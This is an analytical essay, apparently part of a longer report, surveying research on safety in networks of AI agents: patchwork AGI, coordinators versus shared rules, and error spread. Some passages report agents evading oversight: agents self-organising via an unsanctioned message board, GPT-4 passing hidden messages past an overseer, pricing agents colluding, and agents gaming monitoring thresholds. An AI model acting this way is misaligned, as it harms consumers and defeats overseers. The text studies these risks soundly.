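*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) addresses the risk that a network becomes far more capable than anyone intended, whereas the harms discussed so far come from a network that does its job badly. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can perform any task that humans can routinely perform. Most safety methods assume that AGI will be a single system built by a single developer, who can test it and add safeguards. Under the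 paper's "patchwork AGI hypothesis", general capability may first appear in a group of agents that each fall short of it.

The argument from Tomašev and colleagues is partly economic. A model that can do everything is too expensive for most tasks, so businesses buy cheaper specialists. These specialists differ in their tools and surrounding software, and protocols such as MCP and A2A let them find and use one another. Several agents can then share a job that none could do alone. For a financial report, one agent might search for company filings, a second extract the figures and a third write code to analyse the trend, while an orchestrator assigns the work and assembles the result. If enough kinds of work become possible in this way, the network as a whole has general intelligence. Agents might also hire people for narrow or physical tasks while setting the objectives themselves, which Tomašev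 and colleagues would count as a weaker form of patchwork AGI.

The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better orchestrator. Tomašev and colleagues also think it "not inconceivable" that it could happen without a central orchestrator, since agents can borrow skills from one another directly or buy them in a market. The timing depends on the cost of connecting agents. If that cost falls close to zero, the network could grow faster than the means of supervising it.

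People might not recognise such a system when it appeared. A developer can test a model before releasing it, but a network has no developer or release date. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, across a wide enough range of subjects. They also suggest looking for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information, which they call "intelligence cores". Both methods require a record of who is working with whom across the network. Without a coordinator, each firm has only its own small part of that record.

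The hypothesis is a forecast, and Tomašev and colleagues give no example of a patchwork AGI. Hammond and colleagues call their discussion of emergent agency among advanced AI agents quite speculative, and it is their only risk factor without a case study. One premise of the hypothesis is also out of date. Tomašev and colleagues put the limit for most models at software tasks of under three hours, but single models now often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so a single model might reach AGI before a patchwork does. The cost argument is less affected, because an importer who needs a tariff code still has no reason to pay for a model that can do everything.

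The patchwork AGI hypothesis gives reasons both for and against having a coordinator. A coordinator with a view of the network might detect a patchwork AGI forming. But coordinators exist to combine the skills of many agents, and Tomašev and colleagues expect that a better one could cause a sudden jump in capability.

They also want a way to stop such a network. The idea comes from circuit breakers, the automatic rules that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices move too sharply. The mildest version would limit how often a particular agent can call others, and the most drastic would pause all non-essential activity. Overseers would need to keep track of everything an agent has delegated, because stopping that agent may not stop the work it has already handed to others. In the coordinated Hamburg booking, the importer's agent has that record and releases the money last. It can stop the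 job by making no more calls. Without a coordinator, the importer can cancel with the quotes service, but the cancellation has to pass down the chain and may reach the insurer after the payment has gone out.

### Davenport's proposal to outlaw large swarms

*It's the Agents, Stupid!* (Davenport, 2026) argues that governments should outlaw large swarms of agents. Tom Davenport co-wrote an early book on AI agents and doesn't oppose them in general. He thinks that agents need a human in the loop, and that people can follow what agents are doing only when the agents are in groups of "perhaps fewer than ten". Researchers at Google DeepMind hope that agents will be able to monitor one another, but Davenport thinks the monitors have to be human.

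His best-known example is the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI ran the roughly 1,200 agents involved and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that the agents had organised themselves through an unsanctioned message board, with some acting as coordinators. A single operator evidently doesn't guarantee oversight, and agents that start without a coordinator may produce one that no person chose.

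The example supports Davenport's worry more than it supports his limit of ten agents, for which he cites no study. The number of agents is a crude measure of danger, since nine agents with access to a bank's payment system could do more damage than 500 that summarise documents. The ban would also prevent some useful work. Davenport himself calls it impressive that about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics, although OpenAI couldn't rule out that the agents had drawn on a human researcher's data.

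A ban would be easiest to enforce where a coordinator already exists, because an inspector can ask one company how many agents it is running. In a chain of independent firms, each might legally run three agents while the whole chain contained 30, and no firm would know the total. A ban that counted only each firm's own agents would miss the networks that are hardest to watch, and might encourage firms to split a swarm among subsidiaries.

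### When the coordinator is the weak part

A coordinator can fail silently as well as crash. If a freight platform wrongly classifies cordless drills as needing no battery declaration, it will approve every drill booking that lacks one. In a network without a coordinator, some of the insurers would probably get it right. A central check can stop an error from spreading further, but only if the check is sound.

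A more ordinary danger is that human checkers could have too much to review. Suppose a platform handles 1,000 bookings a day, each with five decisions, and a clerk needs two minutes to check one decision. Checking them all would take 10,000 minutes a day, or about 21 clerks working eight hours each on nothing else. Tomašev and colleagues accept that the volume of interactions could make human verification infeasible, and warn that a highly capable system might deliberately overwhelm or manipulate its human checkers.

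The clerks could check only some of the decisions. Ao and colleagues prove that the best rule is to send a decision to a person when deciding automatically has a higher expected loss than review, including the review's cost and delay. If a wrong tariff code costs $400 and a reliable review costs $4, a clerk should check every code with more than a 1% chance of being wrong. But the platform has to estimate that chance. When a service is wrong but appears certain, the estimate will be too low and the code will go through unchecked.

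People may also decline to use the power they have. Hammond and colleagues recount that in 2003 an automated American missile defence system shot down a British plane, killing both people on board. Its operators had a minute to override it but decided to trust it. A coordinator that reads every message may still not understand what the agents are telling each other. In one experiment that Hammond and colleagues describe, GPT-4 passed hidden messages 26% of the time while an equally capable overseer was watching, compared with 18% for the weaker GPT-3.5.

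The most serious objection to a coordinator is that someone could capture it and misuse its powers. A platform's owner could use a safety pause to shut out a competitor, and an attacker could switch the safeguards off. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their own plan needs some central infrastructure, such as a registry of agents' identities, and that powerful people or a patchwork AGI could capture it and use it as a weapon. They call for governors who remain "accountable and incorruptible", but this does little to solve the problem.

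Dividing the coordinator's powers among several parties would limit what anyone could gain by capturing any one party. For example, a freight exchange could keep the record of who delegated what to whom, a bank could hold the power to stop payment, and the importer's agent could go on choosing the insurer and other services. An attacker who took over the exchange could then falsify the record but couldn't move the money. The drawback is that in an emergency the bank would have to act on a record that somebody else keeps.

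## The case for shared rules without a central controller

Dividing a coordinator's powers among several parties still leaves somebody directing the booking, but some researchers think nobody has to direct it. Services could hire one another freely, as firms do in an ordinary market, if they had common rules, identities that are hard to forge, and institutions able to punish cheats. In the Hamburg booking, a freight exchange would verify who runs each of the five services, expel any that cheated, and hear complaints. The exchange wouldn't choose the insurer and might never see the order for the drills.

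### Well-behaved agents at a disadvantage

*When AIs Become Unruly Swarms* (Bariach and Law, 2026) describes a hypothetical fleet of 100 fishing boats leaving harbour. A radio message warns of whales, and 90 boats turn back. The other ten carry on and come home with a catch, while the 90 have nothing to sell. If nobody fines the ten, fewer boats may turn back next time.

Bariach and Law fear that agents will face the same choice in a "digital state of nature", a phrase adapted from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's term for life without a government. Norms, reputation and law imperfectly restrain people, but agents have no equivalent yet. Safer models would help, but any shared environment will also contain agents with other values or none.

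The fishing analogy covers only one way for careful agents to lose. The whales bear the harm, so someone buying cheap fish has no selfish reason to avoid the ten boats. In the Hamburg booking, the importer bears much of the harm from a wrong tariff code and would pay for a careful service if it could recognise one. Suppose one customs service checks every code and charges $3, while another guesses and charges $1. Their answers look the same, so most callers will choose the cheaper service. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev and colleagues warn that this could cause a race to the bottom, because safety checks make agents slower and more expensive to run.

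Shared rules have to include penalties as well as information about quality. A certificate that callers trusted would let the careful customs service charge more, but it would not protect the whales, because that requires someone to fine the boats.

### Prices that no firm agreed

Agents can also harm outsiders when each follows its owner's instructions. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing products. Each agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 and had instructions to maximise its own firm's long-run profit. In each of 300 rounds, each agent received both firms' recent prices and its own sales and profits, wrote plans for the next round and set a price. The agents had no access to the formula that determined sales, couldn't message each other and weren't told that their competitor was a machine.

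Fish and colleagues compared the results with two benchmark prices, assuming each unit costs $1 to supply. At the competitive price, about $1.47, neither firm could gain in a single round by changing its price alone. The monopoly price, about $1.93, is what one owner of both firms would charge. Under the experiment's sales formula, if both firms move from the competitive price to the monopoly price, each firm's sales fall from about 47 units to 36, but its profit rises from about $22 to $34. Either firm could then cut its price to $1.66 and make about $41 that round, while its competitor's profit fell to $20. High prices are therefore unlikely to last unless each firm has some reason not to undercut the other.

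Fish and colleagues did 21 runs with each of two prompts. One included an instruction not to take actions that "undermine profitability", and the other included a reminder that lower prices usually increase sales. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the profitability prompt, total profits came close to the monopoly level.

Avoiding a price war seems to be part of the reason. Only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' plans mentioned price wars, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When Fish and colleagues rewound the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set a substantially higher price. They report that the main findings also hold with the much newer GPT-5.2, so a more capable model doesn't remove the problem.

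The size of the effect depends on the model. Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices exceeded the competitive level in 76% of runs with the profitability prompt but only 29% with the other prompt. Prices rarely reached the monopoly level.

Garra also tested three remedies. A warning in the prompt reduced prices but didn't eliminate the overcharging. The second remedy charged the firms expected damages, a penalty based on the harm from high prices and the chance of detection. Under the profitability prompt, this brought prices close to the competitive level. Adding an active third seller had the strongest effect. These early results come from one model in a simulated market, but they suggest that changing market conditions can work better than giving each agent better instructions.

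### A preference that appeared in groups

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2025) tested whether agents could agree on a convention without anyone proposing it. In the main experiment, 24 agents running the same language model played a naming game. At each step, two agents chosen at random each picked one of ten letters. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent had a record of only its last five games and no information that it belonged to a group.

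Ashery and colleagues found that populations of agents settled on a single letter with all four models they tried. This is partly good news for networks without a coordinator, since freight services might settle on one meaning of "deadline" in the same way. But the populations settled on some letters much more often than chance would predict, even with models whose agents showed no significant preference on their first move.

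To find out why, Ashery and colleagues reduced the choice to Q and M. Agents running Llama 3.1 that had not yet played picked M 50.8% of the time, statistically indistinguishable from an even split. A preference appeared once they had a history. An agent that had played M and then Q, failing to match its partner both times, chose M next 84.8% of the time. An agent that had played Q and then M, also failing both times, chose Q next only 45.1% of the time. As agents met others with longer histories, such differences built up until the population favoured M.

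A tester could have detected the bias in a single agent by giving it the right history. But the relevant histories come from playing with other agents, so a tester who examined each agent on its own might not know which histories to try.

Agents that always used the other letter could also overturn a settled convention. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and the letter. The 2% figure was a single agent in a population of 48.

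It is unclear how far this applies to freight. The letters had no meaning, every agent in a population used the same model, and agents were paired at random. Freight services would use different models and mostly deal with firms they already knew.

### Accidental and designed agent economies

The kind of market agents trade in matters if they can produce prices and conventions that no owner chose. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by whether people designed them or they arose by accident, and by their permeability, which is how much events inside the sandbox affect the human economy and vice versa.

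| Origin | Largely sealed off | Permeable |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | A test market where freight agents trade with play money | A freight exchange with agreed rules and real shipments |
| Accidental | Agents that trade mainly with one another because people find their formats hard to use | Freight agents that hire one another on the open web |

Tomašev and colleagues think the world is heading for the accidental, permeable kind. They cite the 2010 "flash crash" as a warning, in which automated trading is thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. If freight agents reacted to one another in the same way, real shipping could become unaffordable for importers before anyone understood why.

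Giving agents their own currency, with some human oversight of its exchange for ordinary money, would make the sandbox less permeable. A price spiral might then use up the agents' credits without emptying anybody's bank account. But a fully sealed market would be useless, as Tomašev and colleagues accept, because the agents' trades still have to lead to real deliveries, such as the drills to Hamburg.

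No single firm can choose the permeability of the whole economy. If one carrier accepted only the special currency and its rivals took euros, importers would probably go to the rivals. Many firms would have to change together, and Tomašev and colleagues see this difficulty as a reason to expect the accidental outcome unless somebody organises a different one.

### Four layers of defence

*Distributional AGI Safety* gives a more detailed plan. Tomašev and colleagues devised it for the possibility that general intelligence emerges from many narrower agents, but most of it would also suit a freight market. The plan has four layers, so that one may stop what another misses.

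*Market design* sets the terms on which agents trade. Every agent has an identifier tied to a verified legal owner, and a log that is hard to tamper with records what it does. Before taking on high-stakes work, an agent may have to pay a deposit, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds that it acted maliciously or negligently. Agents also pay fees for the harm they cause others. For example, an agent that filled a shared database with near-duplicates would pay a high fee for making everyone else's searches less accurate.

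*Baseline agent safety* is the entry requirement. An agent would need a certificate showing that it resists known attacks, and would have to renew it as tests improved. It would run in its own sandbox, and authorised overseers would have to be able to interrupt it.

*Monitoring and oversight* deals with problems that the entry tests didn't anticipate. Human overseers from several independent bodies could investigate and intervene, using software to help them keep up with the volume of trade. Tomašev and colleagues want to keep some warning thresholds secret, because an agent that knew an alarm went off at 100 transactions a minute could stop at 99.

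*Regulation* comes from outside the market. Governments would set liability rules and limit how much computing power any group of agents could accumulate. Insurers would charge more to cover riskier agents, and licensed private auditors could compete to certify compliance.

Tomašev and colleagues say the four layers together would be robust if they fail for largely unrelated reasons. If each layer independently missed one dangerous agent in ten, only one in 10,000 would get past all four (0.1⁴). But the layers share some parts. The monitors depend on the market's logs, and a court needs the identity register to find an agent's owner. If a corrupted register let 1% of dangerous agents past every layer, at least 100 times as many would get through. Tomašev and colleagues also acknowledge that many of the measures don't yet exist in a usable form.

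### Several institutions instead of one sovereign

Someone would have to run the register, the monitoring and the penalties. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) approaches this problem through Hobbes, who wrote that a representative acting within his authority binds the person he represents. An importer's agent similarly binds the importer. But when thousands of agents make deals their owners authorised, they also produce going prices and standard terms that nobody authorised.

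Hobbes's remedy for disorder was a single sovereign. Baronchelli thinks AI agents are more likely to end up with several sovereigns, with a few platforms each governing their own agents tightly and nobody able to settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer different institutions to hold different powers, as they do in existing markets. The Berkman Klein Center's *Governing AI Agents with Democratic 'Algorithmic Institutions'* (2026), by Virgilio Almeida, Fernando Filgueiras and Ricardo Fabrino Mendonça, also proposes a "polycentric" approach, meaning one with several centres of authority.

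In freight, one body might keep the register of agents and another might monitor prices. A competition authority could impose fines, and an arbitrator could hear complaints.

However, an arbitrator is of little use to people who don't know they got a worse deal. Baronchelli describes Project Deal, a week-long marketplace in December 2025 in which Anthropic's Claude agents bought and sold items for 69 employees. In some runs, a stronger model represented some people and a weaker one represented others. The same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. Yet people with weaker agents rated their deals about as fair as everyone else rated theirs. An arbitrator who waited for complaints would probably have received none, so at least one institution has to compare many deals without being asked.

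Rules might reduce the disadvantage directly. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev and colleagues suggest giving every user's agent an equal budget to bid for shared resources. They concede that more capable agents may still bid more effectively.

Dividing powers also creates a new kind of dispute, between the institutions that hold them. Suppose the register lists an insurer as being in good standing, but the arbitrator has just found it guilty of fraud. Carriers then need to know which institution to rely on. Countries usually resolve such conflicts with a constitution and a final court. An agent market would need an equivalent, and whoever made the final decision would hold some of the power that Baronchelli wants to divide.

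### Whether the rule-setter is a coordinator

A sceptic could say that this position removes the coordinator and then brings it back as a registrar, an inspector and a judge. Sobel and Grimmelmann, in *No Mods, No Masters*, use the word "mirage" for the hope that unchangeable code could replace the people who moderate online communities. An agent market would face a similar difficulty, because code can hold an insurer's deposit but somebody has to decide whether the insurer was negligent. Tomašev and colleagues give such decisions to AI judges, which independent bodies would have to supply.

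Their plan has other features of a coordinator besides its central register. It limits each agent to the tools allowed for its role and blocks payment when a result fails an automatic check. Such a market would inspect some results and overrule some services, though it wouldn't assign the work.

Defenders can reply that setting rules requires much less knowledge and control than directing work. A rule applies to every member and exists before the job begins. The exchange can require all insurers to hold a licence without knowing that 2,000 drills are on their way to Hamburg. To direct the booking, it would need to know about the drills, the route and the competing offers, and firms have good reasons to withhold some of that. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an experiment in a simulated market where an institution enforces rules without directing the agents' work. It notifies agents whether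 they are under review or have incurred a penalty, and it may fine them, but it never rewrites their proposals. Similarly, the expected damages in Garra's experiment changed what a high price was worth to a firm, but the firm still set its own price.

Unlike a coordinator, a rule-setter can go offline without stopping bookings, provided it has already issued each insurer a signed certificate that callers can check themselves. Expelling a member is harder. If callers download the list of expelled insurers once a day, a fraudster expelled in the morning may be able to sell policies until the next day. If callers must check the list before every booking, the list becomes a single point of failure.

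*Virtual Agent Economies*, by Tomašev and colleagues, suggests using both markets and central oversight, at different scales. This seems right, but it makes the boundary between shared rules and central control a matter of degree. An exchange that admits any insurer with a licence is setting a rule, but if it admits only one insurer, it has in effect chosen the insurer for every booking, even though it has never assigned a job.

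An institution that leaves the work to others can still be captured. *How Liberal-Democratic Governments Act Now*, the conclusion of Paul Gowder's book *The Networked Leviathan* (2023), notes that capture has occurred in the governance of ICANN and IANA, which manage the internet's names and addresses but don't decide what websites publish.

Established carriers would have a motive to capture the body that admits new members. In Garra's experiment, an additional seller reduced prices more than damages did, so carriers that could keep newcomers out would block the most effective remedy. Damages would also be harder to use in real freight than in the simulation, where a formula gives the competitive price. A regulator would have to estimate that price, perhaps from records supplied by the carriers it suspected of overcharging.

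## Whether errors spread further without a central checker

A coordinator and a rule-setting exchange can both inspect a result before anyone else relies on it. To test whether this keeps errors from spreading, researchers have built small groups of agents, with and without a central checker, and counted the failures. Their results seem at first to contradict one another. In every experiment, a single owner ran all the agents, chose their models and could read all their messages. The results therefore show how the connections between agents affect errors, but not how separate firms would behave in such a network.

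### The same agents in five arrangements

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of arranging agents. Kim and Liu described 180 configurations under the same title in January 2026, and a later revision of the study covers 260. Each configuration combines one model, one arrangement and one benchmark (a standard set of tasks). The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The six benchmarks cover financial analysis, web browsing, workplace tasks, planning, software repair and command-line work. All the arrangements had the same tools, prompts and budget of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

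| Arrangement | How it works | Error amplification in traces | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | One agent does everything | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent | Three agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers without comparing them | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| Decentralised | Three agents debate as peers for three rounds and try to agree | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
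| Hybrid | An orchestrator directs three agents, which can also message one another | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Centralised | An orchestrator directs three agents and checks their work | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The decentralised agents have no orchestrator, but they check one another's work in the debate. Only the independent agents have no check. The drop in error amplification from 17.2 for independent agents to 7.8 for decentralised ones therefore reflects the presence of checking, and only the further drop to 4.4 reflects having a central checker.

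### What the amplification figures measure

The figure of 17.2 can't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers, because the single agents already failed 53% of the tasks. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (Banu, 2026) proves more generally that if amplification is a ratio of failure probabilities, it can't exceed the number of agents. For example, if each of three agents errs in one job out of 100 and any error spoils the result, they spoil at most three jobs in 100.

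Kim and colleagues define the figure as the extra computation caused by coordination failures. They estimate it from the tokens in execution traces, which are logs of what each agent wrote and did. The figure is somewhat hard to interpret because the highest value belongs to the independent agents, which never message one another and had no coordination failures in a separate count of error types.

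The ratio of failed tasks is a better guide for someone who wants the drills delivered. Kim and colleagues estimate that groups of agents fail about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks as one agent. The pooled success rates imply slightly lower ratios, shown in the last column of the table. By that measure, peers and orchestrators did about equally well, and removing all checking raised the number of failures by 18%.

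Kim and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to predict success from the properties of the AI model, the task and the arrangement of agents. After they controlled for the other factors, error amplification did not significantly predict performance (p = 0.658, so chance alone would produce an association at least this strong about two times in three). It was associated with lower success on tasks that a single agent already handled well, but this association was not significant after correcting for testing 19 predictors at once.

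The lack of a significant effect is only weak evidence that amplification is harmless. Kim and colleagues used one amplification value per arrangement across all benchmarks, and each arrangement also has a single value for overhead, the extra tokens it uses. With only five arrangements, a statistical model can hardly separate the effect of amplification from that of overhead.

### Peers and orchestrators on different tasks

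Average success hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Single agent | Peers | Orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 34.7% | 31.9% |
| Workplace tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% | 62.1% |
| Planning | 56.8% | 33.2% | 28.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 49.4% | 50.6% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 32.2% | 27.8% |

Peers did better than the orchestrator on web browsing, workplace tasks, planning and command-line work, and worse on finance and software. No gap exceeded five percentage points, and the software gap was two tasks out of 180, which is too small to mean anything.

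The task mattered much more than whether the agents worked as peers or under an orchestrator. Both arrangements did far better than a single agent on finance, where one agent can read regulatory news while another searches company filings. Both did far worse than a single agent on planning tasks in the game Minecraft. To make a stone wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved six blocks into place and crafted the wall. An orchestrator assigned the recipe to one agent and the crafting to another, and had a third check an inventory that everyone could already see. The extra messages between agents used up tokens they needed for the task.

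The orchestrator caught somewhat more errors of certain kinds. Single agents contradicted themselves in 12% to 19% of cases, peers in 11.5% and centralised groups in 9.1%. Peers left out something already established in 11.2% of cases, and centralised groups in 8.3%. But this didn't lead to more completed tasks overall, perhaps because an orchestrator can catch a contradiction and still have divided the work badly.

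*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (2026) objects that Kim and colleagues' statistical model doesn't separate the effect of task size from the effect of how the agents are arranged. A long task has more chances for error and may also be easier to divide, so part of the apparent effect of the arrangement could be due to length.

A smaller test more closely resembles a network of separate firms, whose services would probably run on different models. Kim and colleagues mixed stronger and weaker models in 13 groups on the web-browsing benchmark. The mixed groups with an orchestrator did 12.6 percentage points worse on average than similar groups made up only of the stronger model, while the mixed groups of peers did 2.0 points better. The result comes from only one benchmark, but it suggests that an orchestrator's advantage may not carry over to groups that mix stronger and weaker models.

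Kim and colleagues' best-supported finding is that groups help less once a single agent succeeds on about 45% of tasks. They later published the work as *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026). Most of the models they tested, such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are well behind the best models of late 2026, so a single agent would now pass that threshold on more tasks. But a freight booking still needs several services, because even a more capable agent can't issue an insurance policy without an insurer.

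### Agents that do bad work

Kim and colleagues let errors arise naturally, while other researchers inject faults on purpose to see how each arrangement handles a known error. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, an older study separate from *TRUST*. They made one agent faulty at a time in six existing systems, using two methods. One rewrote the agent's instructions so that it did its usual job but introduced errors that were hard to notice. The other intercepted the agent's messages and replaced a fifth of the lines or sentences with wrong ones.

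Huang and colleagues scored six systems from 0 to 100 on writing code, solving mathematical puzzles, translating and judging texts. In the two linear systems, each agent passed its work to the next. In the two flat systems, agents messaged one another in both directions. The two hierarchical systems had a higher-level agent above others that also talked among themselves. Faulty agents reduced the average score by 5.5 points in hierarchical systems, 10.5 in flat ones and 23.7 in linear ones. Scores fell most on code, by 22.6 points, compared with 4.7 on translation.

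These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, so the sizes of the drops are mainly of historical interest, but the explanation for the resilience of hierarchies should stay relevant longer. Huang and colleagues attribute it to a higher-level agent that receives several answers to the same question. In one of the hierarchical systems, two agents debate and a third judges between them. If one debater is faulty, the judge can still compare its answer with the other debater's.

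A hierarchy doesn't always provide that comparison. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* points out that agents working on different sub-tasks don't duplicate one another's work, so one wrong part can spoil the whole result. In the coordinated Hamburg booking, the importer's agent can look for mismatches between documents, but it has only one tariff code. To get the advantage the judge had, it would need to ask a second customs service.

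The study also included only two systems of each kind, each with its own roles and prompts, so some of the gap may have come from differences other than topology, such as better prompts.

Huang and colleagues then tried two remedies on a linear system in which one agent analyses a programming problem, another writes the code and a third tests it. The "Inspector" is an extra agent that intercepts every message and corrects errors, much as a central checker would. The "Challenger" adds to each agent's instructions so that it can question the work it receives.

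| Remedy | Score with no faulty agent | Score with faulty instructions | Score with altered messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.2 | 43.3 | 40.9 |
| Agents challenge one another | 74.6 | 70.7 | 72.0 |
| An inspector checks every message | 76.4 | 74.4 | 67.7 |
| Both | 76.8 | 75.0 | 73.8 |

Challenges between agents recovered 83% of the loss from faulty instructions, compared with 95% for the central inspector, and 88% of the loss from altered messages, compared with 76% for the inspector. In this system, at least, most of the benefit of checking was available without a central checker.

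This result is encouraging for networks without a coordinator, because each firm can tell its own agent to question what it receives. But the agents in the experiment all ran on the same model, so the tester had the same coding knowledge as the coder. Huang and colleagues give this shared knowledge as a reason challenges work. A payment service might lack the knowledge of tariffs needed to challenge a customs code for cordless drills.

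### Messages that go wrong

A worker's message can also arrive late, incomplete or not at all, even when the worker has done its job correctly. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, studied such faults in more than 29,000 runs, using three recent models from DeepSeek and Qwen on 100 tasks that included online shopping, website administration and software repair. In 15,882 runs, a fault reached its intended message. These faults removed messages, delayed them, replaced them with old ones, cut out parts of them or changed their meaning.

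Flat networks completed 53.0% of tasks under these faults, compared with 3.3% for sequential networks and 3.2% for hierarchical ones. Every run had a fault, so the low figures don't mean that chains of agents nearly always fail in practice. But the ranking appears to contradict Huang and colleagues' finding that hierarchies are the most resilient.

The two studies use the same words for different topologies. In the sequential network of Zhou and colleagues, a planner instructs a worker, the worker sends its evidence to a verifier, and the verifier reports to a deciding agent. The flat network adds one link to this chain, carrying the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent, but its agents don't debate as peers. In the hierarchical network, a supervisor instructs one worker, then checks the evidence and decides. Unlike the judge in the older study, this supervisor never has two answers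 to compare.

The benefit of the extra link depended on when the fault struck. When the worker's evidence failed to reach the next agent, the flat network's success rate was about 66.5 percentage points higher than that of either alternative. When a fault changed the meaning of that evidence, the advantage was 41 to 42 points. When the fault struck earlier, before the extra link had anything to carry, the difference was less than one point. If the worker never receives its instructions, it has no evidence to send by either route.

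Changing the model helped much less, since even a capable agent can't use evidence it never receives. On a matched set of runs, switching to the flat network fixed 19% to 27% of failures, while switching to another model fixed at most 4.5%.

Some of the flat network's advantage would disappear in a system with ordinary safeguards. In a separate test, Zhou and colleagues had agents resend missing requests and ignore duplicates, which raised success from 0% to 100% for lost and duplicated messages. Resending adds little overhead and doesn't need a different topology. These safeguards did little for messages that arrived with wrong or missing content, because nothing prompted the agents to ask for them again.

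### A checker and a second evidence path

The two sets of results are consistent because they concern different faults. A checker helps when a worker is wrong, if the checker has another answer to compare or some independent way to judge. A second evidence path helps when a worker is right but its message gets lost or damaged. If a worker chooses the wrong tariff code, sending it by a second route doesn't correct it, and a checker can't compare a code that never arrives.

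Suppose the customs service in the Hamburg booking gets 4% of codes wrong, and 4% of its messages to the routing service are lost. If nobody resends anything and all these faults are independent, 7.8% of bookings have a wrong or missing code (1 − 0.96 × 0.96). Adding a second route that also loses 4% of messages reduces this to 4.2%, and nearly all the remaining faults are wrong codes. A checker that corrects three-quarters of the wrong codes reduces it to 5.0% on its own. Using both reduces it to 1.2%. The better single remedy depends on which fault is more common, and a network's designer may not know that in advance.

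Neither remedy works if the fault affects everything it relies on. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having agents check evidence and fetch it again when it looked wrong. This rescued all 18 runs of the sequential network when only the first delivery was corrupt, but none when the fault also affected the new delivery. The flat network still succeeded in that second case because its direct link was intact, but it failed in all 18 runs when the fault reached that link too.

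A mistake in the original request can have a similarly wide effect. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) found that errors in the task description shared by all the agents reduced accuracy more than errors in one agent's input, in every combination tested. If the importer's order gives the wrong weight for the drills, all five services may do their work correctly and agree on the wrong shipment.

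The coordinator-free Hamburg booking is mostly a chain, the topology that did worst with bad workers and no better than a hierarchy with bad messages, so its weakness isn't due only to the lack of a coordinator. The customs service could send its code directly to the importer as well as to the routing service, and the routing service could ask for the reasons behind a code that looked odd. Researchers could add such a link or instruction themselves in the experiments, but separate firms would have to agree on who receives the extra copy, and the importer might have to pay for it.

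### Silent failures under a second path

The flat network might seem to have a problem with silent failures. Among runs with complete records, Zhou and colleagues found that 51.6% of its failures were silent, compared with 18.6% for the sequential network and 18.1% for the hierarchical one. They counted a failure as silent if the work continued after the fault, with no immediate rejection or stop, and then ended in failure. But the flat network also failed much less often. Multiplying each failure rate by the silent share gives the number of silent failures per run:

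| | Sequential | Hierarchical | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that failed | 94.6% | 94.7% | 32.1% |
| Share of failures that were silent | 18.6% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Silent failures per 100 runs | 17.6 | 17.1 | 16.6 |
| Other failures per 100 runs | 77.0 | 77.6 | 15.5 |

Silent failures, in which the network returned a wrong result with no visible error, were about equally common in all three networks, at roughly 17 per 100 runs. The second path prevented about four-fifths of the other failures but almost none of the silent ones. An importer who judged such a network by its visible failures would therefore overestimate how much safer it had become.

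Most silent failures came from messages that were incomplete but still readable. In one run, a verifier accepted a message that lacked three required pieces of evidence. The final answer was correct, but Zhou and colleagues counted the run as a failure because the task required evidence for the answer. Some of their silent failures are therefore results that nobody could verify, which are not necessarily wrong.

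Errors can also go unnoticed when a run succeeds. In a smaller set of tests with altered or incomplete evidence, the flat network completed every run, but in 97.2% of them some agent had accepted incorrect evidence. The direct link supplied the right evidence before the final decision. A firm that looked only at the outcome would have no reason to repair the faulty link.

### Errors that start at the centre

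A central checker can contain other agents' errors but spread its own throughout the system. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) compared errors that start in different places in a star-shaped system, where a supervisor exchanges messages with several workers. An error planted at one worker reached 9.7% of the system, while an error planted at the supervisor reached all of it.

The same study gives a simple condition for an error to start growing. Let β be the rate at which an error passes along a link between two agents, and let δ be the rate at which an agent that has accepted the error drops it. Let ρ be a number that measures how densely the agents are connected. An error spreads at first if

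βρ > δ.

For five agents, ρ is 2 if one of them is a hub linked to the other four, and 4 if every agent is linked to every other. If β is 0.2 and δ is 0.5, an error dies out in the hub network, because 0.2 × 2 is less than 0.5, but grows in the fully connected one, because 0.2 × 4 is more than 0.5. If errors passed equally easily along every link, a group of peers all linked to one another would be riskier than a group linked through a hub.

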